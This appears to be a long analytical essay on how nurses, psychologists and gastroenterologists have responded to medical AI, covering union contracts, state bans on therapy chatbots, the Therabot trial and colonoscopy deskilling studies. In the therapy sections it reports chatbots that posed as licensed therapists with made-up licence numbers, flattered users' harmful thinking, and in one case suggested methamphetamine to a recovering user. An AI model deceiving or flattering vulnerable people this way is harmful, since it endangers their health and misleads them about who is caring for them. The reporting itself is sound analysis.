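When a nurse and a score disagree, researchers have to compare both with what later happened to the patient to find out which was right. In the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis alarm, about one alert in eight was correct, which supports the union's complaint about false alarms. The test gives less support to the claim by the union's Michelle Mahon that "we outperform them", which she made about such tools in Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. Nurses may well be better on average, but an alarm can still help by catching patients whom staff have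 missed, and the Michigan one caught a few.

Nurses appear less hostile to AI in other surveys. In one by McKinsey, a consulting firm, 64% wanted more AI tools in their work. McKinsey also has an interest, since it sells advice to hospitals. But the two results are compatible, because a nurse can want software that cuts paperwork and distrust software that sets staffing. The two groups of respondents may also work in different settings. According to McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, 21% of nurses in physician practices were heavy users of AI, compared with 5% in acute care hospitals, where most NNU members work.

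### Whether "safety" means jobs

A sceptic can make a good case that NNU's safety argument is really a labour argument. The union complained about electronic records and telehealth in similar terms before it complained about AI, and its remedy is usually more nurses, whatever the technology. *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote* (Kuchno, 2026) reports that Massachusetts nurses rallied outside an AI forum in September 2026 to demand investment in staff, two days before a vote on authorising a strike.

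Nurses can defend their jobs as a safety measure in a way that radiologists cannot. If accurate software replaces a radiologist, patients may be no worse off. But nurses also turn patients, give drugs and notice when someone looks grey, and large studies have repeatedly found higher death rates in hospitals where each nurse has more patients. If AI leads a hospital to cut nurses, it can therefore harm patients even when its output is correct.

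I think the reply works for some cuts but not others. The studies mostly compare hospitals, and a well-staffed hospital may have other advantages, such as more money. They also describe wards where nurses did all the charting. If software saved each nurse an hour a shift, somewhat fewer nurses might give the same care. The evidence supports having enough nurses, but the number needed depends partly on what the software does.

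Nurses seem to worry more about patients than about jobs. AMN Healthcare's *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025) asked nurses familiar with AI for their top three concerns, and 45% chose patient safety while 26% chose job replacement. AMN, which supplies hospitals with temporary staff, has no obvious reason to play down fear for jobs. Still, people may prefer to give the more selfless answer, so the unions' demands are better evidence. Unions have asked for both a right to overrule software and a ban on replacing nurses with it. A right to overrule saves hardly any jobs, so a union that asks for one is probably thinking of patients or of its members' authority. A ban on replacement would apply even to software that had proved safer, which makes it at least partly a labour demand.

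### What the contracts contain

The University of California's (2026) contract with the California Nurses Association, NNU's affiliate, covers more than 25,000 nurses from November 2025 to January 2030. Under its article on new technology, AI "shall not limit the Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment". The parties accept that new technology may change what nurses do, but the university may not use it to "replace the Nurse's role in delivery of care". Members of a nurses' committee may take part in selecting, designing and validating new tools.

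However, the committee can only make recommendations. Another article reserves the university's right to introduce new methods and equipment, and nurses can file a grievance (a formal complaint under the contract) only if the change breaks an express provision. The ban on replacement is such a provision, so a nurse who believed that software had taken over bedside care could file a grievance, though an arbitrator would have to decide what "role" means.

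The clause's wording points to the union as its source. National Nurses United's *RNs In Motion*, a handbook for members, contains model language under which technology shall not limit a nurse's judgment in caring for patients, "nor from acting as patient advocate". The quoted phrase does not fit the grammar of the sentence, and the university's contract contains the same error, which two sets of negotiators are unlikely to have made independently. The handbook's language may have been copied from an earlier contract rather than the reverse, but the union was a party either way. The union wrote the model language for technology in general, without mentioning AI, and the university's contract extends it to AI.

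Hospitals seem unlikely to offer such clauses unprompted. Mission Hospital in North Carolina agreed in 2024 not to use AI without the union's approval, according to NNU. "It definitely wasn't something the hospital wanted to hand us," the nurses' chief representative, Hannah Drummond, told Healthcare Brew. This veto goes further than California's clause, and the union could use it to block a well-tested tool as easily as a bad one.

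Bargaining does not always involve a fight over AI itself. The California deal cancelled a strike that National Nurses United had planned in sympathy with another union. The contract also raised wages by at least 18.5% over four years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*, so nobody outside the talks can tell what, if anything, the nurses gave up for the AI clause. Kaiser agreed with a different group, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, to involve workers in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections by November 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

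In New York, AI was one of the issues in a strike by about 15,000 nurses that began on 12 January 2026. Days before the deadline, eight other hospitals had agreed to language on AI, according to National Nurses United. The striking nurses won AI clauses in February. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026) quotes the NewYork-Presbyterian clause, which lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use clinical judgment instead. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", the hospital and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts".

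Schreiber writes for a socialist site that is hostile to the union's leaders, but the quoted words support his complaint that the clause guarantees discussions, not jobs. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, had described the New York contracts as protecting nurses from losing their jobs to AI, which is considerably more than a duty to meet.

### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

On 28 May, Montefiore, a Bronx hospital where nurses had won a similar clause, wrote to twelve nurses that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. They worked in utilization review, reading patients' charts and making the case to insurers for the care that doctors had ordered. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the union NYSNA accused Montefiore of breaching the new contract by replacing them with AI-powered software from the company Datavant. The union filed a grievance alleging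 that Montefiore had sent the notices without first meeting with union representatives, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026).

Montefiore called the union's account misleading and described the software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). One of the nurses said managers had told them that Datavant was not AI. The Real News Network points out that Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website. The description matters, as it does with the FDA's "intended use", because the duty to meet may never arise if the software is not AI. The word "directly" in the NewYork-Presbyterian clause leaves a similar gap, since a hospital could blame a reorganisation or an outside contractor for the lost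 jobs.

The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) concludes that the contract contains no meaningful protection. This slightly overstates the case, because the clause gave the union grounds for a formal complaint and a reason to demand information. But when a union wins a grievance over a missed meeting, the only remedy may be that the employer has to hold the meeting.

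The safety argument is also weaker here than on a ward, because these nurses did not work at the bedside and studies of staffing and deaths do not cover them. The union argued that software may drop complicated cases, so that an insurer never approves a patient's surgery. This is plausible, and Montefiore could check it by comparing how many denials it overturned before and after the change. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked it to stop the layoffs and to keep a licensed nurse on the final review. The second request would address most of the danger to patients, and Montefiore could grant it and still employ fewer than twelve nurses.

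### Who may be called a nurse

A contract binds only the hospital that signs it, so nurses without a union need a law to get the same rights. Oregon passed a much narrower law. It began as a bill from Travis Nelson, a nurse and state representative, to stop any "nonhuman" entity from using the title of nurse. Nelson was responding to nurses' anxiety after a technology company announced a $9-an-hour AI program that could take over work from nurses who earn ten times as much, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025).

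Nelson gave his colleagues a different reason. His one-page summary, *Nurse Title Protections*, describes the problem as confusion about who is providing care, and the Oregon Legislature recorded patient confusion among the issues its members discussed. The bill passed the House 53 to 4. The governor signed it in June 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2748* (2025). The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* records that supporters of a similar bill there cited patient safety, transparency and worker protections, and pointed to Oregon's law.

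A nurse wrote the Oregon bill, and it followed the announcement that had alarmed nurses. Both facts suggest that the profession influenced the law. It is unclear from the wording whether fear for jobs or concern for patients mattered more. Legislators with no stake in nursing also had good reason to vote for the bill, because patients should know whether they are talking to a person and the bill cost the state nothing. The law protects only the title, so an Oregon hospital can still give the $9 program a nurse's tasks if it calls the program something else.

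## Psychologists and psychiatrists on therapy chatbots

Nurses are usually nearby to object when a hospital's software goes wrong, but someone who tells a chatbot about their depression generally has no clinician involved. In December 2024 the American Psychological Association asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. Social workers in Illinois sought stricter limits, and in August 2025 they won a law that bars software from conducting therapy. By November 2026 seven states had what the trade press calls bans on therapy chatbots, although researchers had found in a randomised trial that one such chatbot helped people with depression and anxiety.

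### Why there is no clinician in the loop

According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), people turn to two kinds of generative AI for emotional support. The first is general-purpose and companion chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, which companies sell for information, entertainment or friendship. The second is wellness apps, which companies sell to help with stress or well-being without making medical claims. Because medical device rules depend on intended use, the FDA does not regulate most of these products, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes. Lonely or depressed customers may still use them as therapists.

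This makes the usual remedy, requiring a human in the loop, hard to apply. Radiologists could ask that a radiologist check every scan because radiologists were already reading them. A therapy chatbot replies within seconds, at any hour, to people who may have no therapist. If a clinician had to approve each reply, the company would be selling a different and much more expensive service. The requirement is therefore close to a ban on the product, and most of the argument since 2024 has been about whether to impose it.

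### What the psychologists asked for

Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. He asked it to investigate chatbot makers, including Character.AI, where users create and talk to fictional characters. Harrison Dupré reports the request in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. Harris (2025) dates Evans's letter to December 2024 and describes the Florida lawsuit it cited, over a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after talking to a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist.

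Evans repeated the warning to an FTC panel in February 2025. He said chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others because companies had programmed the chatbots to reinforce a user's thinking rather than challenge it (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). He called the algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do", according to *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

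Evans made two complaints that need different remedies. A false claim to hold a licence is deception, which the FTC exists to stop, and a company can fix it by changing what the character says about itself. That change would not address the second complaint, because a chatbot that says it is software can still agree with a suicidal teenager. Psychologists were not the only ones to complain about deception. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and a coalition of other groups complained to regulators in all 50 states about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that gave made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

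In November 2025, the association issued a broader advisory. It told the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, but accepted that they might support treatment by a human professional. It asked policymakers to make it illegal for chatbots to pose as licensed professionals, and asked developers to submit mental health products to independent audits before release. It also wanted psychologists involved throughout the development of safeguards, which would create work for its members and presumably improve the safeguards.

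By 2026 the association was also advising people on how to use chatbots more safely. Its June guide suggests checking a chatbot's advice and limiting use so that it does not displace sleep, work or time with other people, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). This change fits an April survey of 1,242 psychologists, in which about three in four said patients had talked to them about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026).

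The American Psychiatric Association (also abbreviated APA) represents medical doctors, and its members are divided about AI. The association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) summarizes a member survey in which 40% called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional strategies, 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain. These answers concern AI that assists treatment, so they are weak evidence of what psychiatrists think of a chatbot working alone. Concern about training was more widespread. In the association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

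### How a chatbot could make someone worse

Most of the harms described in the psychologists' advisory come from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Companies train chatbots to be agreeable and often design them to keep people talking. A therapist supports patients but also challenges beliefs that are making them ill.

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep asking whether they left the stove on. Reassurance brings relief for a few minutes but strengthens the urge to ask again. A friend gets tired of answering and a therapist deliberately declines to, but a chatbot will reassure the person as often as they ask. The same tendency to agree is more dangerous for somebody with delusions, since each reply can confirm a false belief and add detail to it.

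The association also said that an isolated person can become dependent on a chatbot and come to prefer it to other people, and that chatbots can fail in a crisis. It called their handling of emergencies "limited and unpredictable". A therapist can notice a flat voice or a change in appearance, while most chatbots work from text or speech alone.

Much of the public evidence for such failures consists of single conversations. When Illinois passed its law, officials cited a news report in which a therapy chatbot suggested "a small hit of meth" to a made-up user with a past addiction. The state's social workers described what seems to be the same case, saying that a chatbot had told a journalist it was acceptable to use methamphetamine before driving a cab. These cases show that a chatbot can fail badly, but not how often it does. *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, a response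 to the advisory from the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, cites independent testing as further evidence of danger to young people.

How often a chatbot gives dangerous replies to people in crisis matters a great deal, but a small test can't measure this if such replies are rare. If a chatbot gave a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 crisis conversations, someone who tested 100 would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but ten million such conversations a year would produce about 1,000 dangerous replies. To compare that with human care, researchers would also need to know how often therapists miss a suicide risk, and how many of the chatbot's users would otherwise have talked to nobody.

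The psychologists' survey is not much help here. Nearly all respondents (97%) agreed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce harmful behaviour, but almost anyone would agree that this is possible. Psychologists also hear mainly from people who are in treatment, and seldom from those who used a chatbot, felt better and never booked an appointment.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence in favour of therapy chatbots comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained on conversations based on established forms of psychotherapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned them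 to Therabot or a waiting list.

Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages overstate the chatbot's effect, because some depressed people improve without treatment. The trial accounted for this by comparing users with people on a waiting list, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more for all three conditions.

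The Therabot trial used a waiting list as its comparison group, which is a weak test. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, while people with a chatbot expect it to help and receive regular attention, so part of the benefit may come from expectation. The trial also cannot show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist, since nobody in the comparison group was assigned one.

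The Therabot trial was too small to reveal much about rare harms. It covered three conditions and split participants into two groups, which left an average of 35 people in each combination. If about half the participants used Therabot, the trial would more likely than not have included no cases of a serious harm that affects one user in 200. The researchers warned that generative AI could be dangerous to people in crisis if clinicians did not oversee it.

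The Therabot results also do not apply to the products that alarmed the psychologists. Heinz and colleagues wrote that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The American Psychological Association made the same distinction, accepting that some purpose-built apps may relieve stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety but finding no strong evidence for general-purpose chatbots. The Dartmouth researchers could therefore be right about Therabot and Evans right about Character.AI, in which case a law that treats the two products alike would be unsuitable for at least one of them.

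### The Illinois law

Illinois's governor signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. The act prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Act also restricts what therapists may do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, with the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI do any of the following:

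- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

The second item goes well beyond requiring supervision. A psychologist who had clients practise with Therabot between sessions would break the law even after reading every conversation. The law makes no exception for products that have done well in trials or that the FDA has authorised. The radiology societies asked the FDA to wait for better evidence before allowing autonomous AI, but in Illinois no evidence would make this use of a chatbot legal unless legislators changed the law.

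The Act's effect on ChatGPT is much less clear. The Act defines therapy very broadly, covering services that "improve" a person's mental health, but it exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The social workers' association told members that a chatbot offering advice or emotional support in a therapeutic manner now falls within the state's authority. A company could reply that its chatbot does not purport to offer therapy. The law therefore applies most clearly to products that openly call themselves therapy, which include both the worst impostors and the few products that researchers have designed and tested to provide it.

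The Act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so its limits on how those professionals use AI do not appear to apply to psychiatrists. A literal reading would also bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which legislators almost certainly did not intend. The state medical society supported the bill.

### Who wrote the state laws

*NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously* (2025), from the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, calls the bill that became the Illinois law "an initiative of NASW-IL". The chapter also chose the Act's name. Its initials spell WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, and this joke is the law's only reference to machines ending the world. In a release from the chapter, Kyle Hillman, its director of legislative affairs, applied the computer's conclusion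 about nuclear war, that "the only winning move is not to play", to replacing therapists with AI.

The state was equally open about wanting to protect jobs. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the department that licenses professionals, says the Act will protect patients from unqualified AI "while also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Officials rarely admit that a safety rule is also meant to protect jobs. The department helped develop the bill, so this motive cannot be attributed to the social workers alone.

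The timing limits how much credit the psychologists can take for the bill. A legislator introduced it on 28 January 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), before Evans spoke to the FTC panel and about nine months before the advisory. The psychologists' letter of December 2024 came before the bill, but Illinois legislators had already held a hearing on AI in health care during 2024, where experts warned against treating AI as a cheap substitute for medical expertise.

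Five more states passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026, and most of these laws rely on the state's power to license mental health professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026).

| State | Enacted in 2026 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1 April | Nobody may develop or deploy AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
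| Maine | 13 April | AI may not provide therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | 3 June | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on therapists' own use of AI |
| Vermont | 17 June | AI may not deliver mental health services independently |
| Rhode Island | 22 June | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy |

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adds Illinois and Nevada to reach seven. The laws Ruder calls bans differ widely. Tennessee's, as summarised, restricts what a chatbot can claim to be, much as Oregon's law restricts the title of nurse, so a company could comply by describing its product honestly. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey by the maker of a rival kind of app, counts six states, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Moen left out laws that were not available from an official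 source.

Similar wording suggests that Maine drew on the Illinois law. Illinois requires a therapist to keep full responsibility for "all interactions, outputs, and data use associated with" an AI system, and the law firm Orrick uses the same phrase in its summary of Maine's law. Both states also divide permitted uses into "administrative" and "supplementary" support. The two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen the same terms independently, though a shared model bill would explain the overlap as well as direct copying.

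Judging by *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* in Becker's Behavioral Health, California's bill, SB 903, contained all four of the Illinois prohibitions, including the one on detecting emotions. The California Legislature's *Mental health professionals*, an analysis of the bill, lists the California Psychological Association among the groups that brought it forward. The others were associations for family therapists and behavioural health providers, and a health workers' union.

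The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Professional groups could thus get their text through a legislature almost unopposed and still not get a law. The lopsided votes also suggest that other laws may have passed because few legislators wanted to vote for AI therapists after well-publicised lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, whoever had written the bills. The professions probably influenced what the laws prohibit more than whether states acted.

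The evidence that the American Psychological Association's demands influenced legislation is weaker. Tennessee enacted almost exactly what the association had asked for in its advisory five months earlier, so the timing fits. But the consumer groups had made the same complaint before the advisory appeared, and a rule against impersonating a professional is obvious enough that legislators might have written it anyway.

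### The FDA's committee

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot. The agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes it as a product that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA then asked what would change if the chatbot were sold without a prescription, diagnosed depression on its own, treated several conditions or served children.

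The committee thought chatbots could provide earlier and wider access to therapy, particularly in rural areas. It was more comfortable with them treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It wanted independent investigators to run long trials, and thought a waiting list might not be an ideal comparison. It also discussed requiring proof that an autonomous chatbot performs as well as one with human involvement. Members suggested a single-tap button for reaching emergency help. Craven (2025) wrote in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that some members "seemed shocked" by the FDA's questions.

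These conditions would be demanding, but a good product could meet them. The FDA might then authorise a chatbot that Illinois psychologists could not let their clients use, which would put federal and state policy in conflict.

The psychologists' advisory, published the same month, also called for trials that compare chatbots with more than a waiting list. Researchers often make this criticism, so the overlap is not evidence that either body influenced the other. The association had asked the FDA to address the gap between what companies say their products are for and how people use them. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair said at the outset that the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI. The meeting therefore left the association's request largely unanswered.

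The committee can only advise. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) described the FDA as "just beginning" to develop its approach. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices would also affect a prescription chatbot if it became policy.

### People who have no therapist

Critics can object that these laws protect therapists from competition and harm people who cannot get a therapist. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, says there are on average 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who held 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks and gave each patient 12 sessions would treat 100 people a year, or one in 16 of those 1,600. Jacobson has an interest in Therabot's success,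 but the psychologists' advisory also describes a shortage of providers and says insurers' terms discourage many providers from taking insured patients.

Hillman answers in NASW-Illinois' *NASW-IL Advocacy At Work* (2025) that the idea of AI filling the shortage is "a dangerous myth", because therapy requires human connection, trust and accountability. The accountability argument is strong, since a therapist can lose a licence and a client can complain to somebody. But the Therabot trial is evidence that, at least over a short period, some people can get better without human connection and trust.

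That trial's weakness matters less here than it did for the FDA. As with Sedasys, the right comparison depends on what care the person would otherwise get. A waiting list is close to the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get nothing, even if expectation accounts for some of the gain, but beating it shows very little about a chatbot's value to someone who would otherwise see a therapist.

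The psychologists had a better reply than Hillman's. They warned that the promise of AI "must not become an excuse to disinvest" in human staff. If insurers and governments can point to a cheap chatbot, they may feel less pressure to pay for therapists, and poor patients could be left with software indefinitely. The fear is reasonable, though therapists would also have it for their own sake. But a ban does not train or pay any therapists. It may send people from products marketed as therapy to general-purpose chatbots, which the laws cover less clearly and which have less evidence of benefit.

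Fear of replacement does not seem widespread among psychologists. The American Psychological Association (2026) reported that only 24% of respondents to its 2026 survey expected patients ever to prefer chatbots to human professionals. The content of the demands is more informative than the survey. A rule against false credentials protects patients and places almost no burden on an honest company, while a rule that only licensed people may conduct therapy is partly a way to protect jobs, like the nurses' ban on replacement. The Illinois department more or less said so.

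One of the research questions in the national association's advisory is whether AI tools can safely and effectively support patients on long clinical waiting lists. An Illinois psychologist would have trouble testing this at her own clinic because the Act has no exception for research.

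## Colonoscopy and the fear that doctors lose their skill

The Illinois law keeps a licensed person in charge of therapy, as many rules on medical AI do for other kinds of care. Such rules protect patients only while that person stays skilled. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on a tool, and the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, researchers reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, but in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. In 2026, a larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Medical societies now advise doctors to maintain and measure their unaided skill, but the advice isn't binding.

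### How AI looks for polyps

Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the doctor steers the camera towards it.

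The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three gets the same credit as one who finds all four. The rate also counts tiny growths the same as large ones, although fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer, according to a clinical expert who spoke to NICE, which advises England's health service on new technology.

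### The Polish study

The four centres had joined a trial of AI in cancer screening, and late in 2021 they installed detection software made by Olympus. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so doctors who had become used to AI still did many colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the software arrived. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

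| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of six percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed its size. The doctors also found adenomas less often with AI on than they had before they had any AI, though that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Deskilling would explain this if the doctors searched less carefully every day and the software made up for only part of the loss, but so would anything else that made adenomas harder to find in those months.

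Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the detection rate could have fallen because doctors were tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this directly because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera.

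The fall was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates. The researchers told The Hospitalist that this was unexpected, but in the paper they acknowledged it could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to the average.

It is unclear how much the fall would matter to patients. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, in unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived (0.063 per procedure) as before (0.062). Because these growths are uncommon, the study could have missed a modest change.

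The researchers became more cautious. They had told The Hospitalist that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025, replying to letters in the journal, they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that better studies must determine whether the effect is real. One of them, Yuichi Mori, has received consultancy fees from Olympus, which would be unlikely to bias him toward this result.

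Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. The remedy would differ, because a doctor who has got used to waiting for a box to appear may need only a reminder to search, while one who can no longer recognise a subtle adenoma needs practice.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that Norway's national registry already collects.

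Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost unaided skill, but the margin of error includes a possible fall of roughly five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

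The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

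There is little other evidence. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, but doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that evidence of deskilling is emerging in several fields. Its headline calls the early results "not good", which is too bleak for colonoscopy given the Norwegian trial published a month earlier.

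Trainees face a different danger, which is that they might never acquire the skill. The evidence so far is limited but not alarming. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better afterwards on measures of quality. In the Norwegian trial, three of the seven less experienced doctors each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing access to AI, too few to tell much about any of the three.

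### Why guideline panels disagreed about the same trials

In 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. But one trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found no significant increase in the detection rate with AI, and a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies from ordinary practice found no improvement either.

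Budzyń and colleagues think deskilling could help explain the gap. A trial that compared only the Polish examinations done after AI arrived would have seemed to show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the same doctors' rate had been 28.4% before they had AI. If doctors in other trials had also come to depend on AI, their unaided detection rates would have been lower, and the trials would have overstated AI's benefit. This explanation relies on the Polish fall being real and caused by AI.

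The trials did not last long enough to show whether finding more adenomas prevents cancer, so researchers estimated this with a computer model. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, give its results for 10,000 people over ten years:

- **Cancers:** 71 with AI and 82 without, though the margin of error runs from 35 fewer with AI to 17 more.
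- **Deaths from bowel cancer:** 13 with AI and 15 without, a difference that is also very uncertain.
- **People needing follow-up colonoscopies:** 3,280 with AI and 2,645 without.

By these figures, about 58 more people would need follow-up for each cancer prevented (635 ÷ 11). Whether that is worthwhile depends on how people weigh a small, uncertain chance of avoiding cancer against inconvenience, anxiety and the removal of harmless growths.

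In 2025, three panels disagreed about using AI in colonoscopy. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) weakly recommended it for screening and follow-up examinations, after a vote of 13 to 6. In *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), *The BMJ*'s panel weakly recommended against routine use. In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation because the evidence about cancer and deaths was so uncertain.

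The panels drew on largely the same evidence and disagreed mainly about what patients would want. *The BMJ*'s panel included three patients, while ESGE chose its panel from its own members, who might be more willing than patients to accept extra colonoscopies. But six of those members voted against AI, so membership explains only part of the difference. ESGE did not ask its panel to weigh deskilling as a harm, and the Polish study appeared five months after the European guidelines.

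### A threat to doctors that is also a threat to patients

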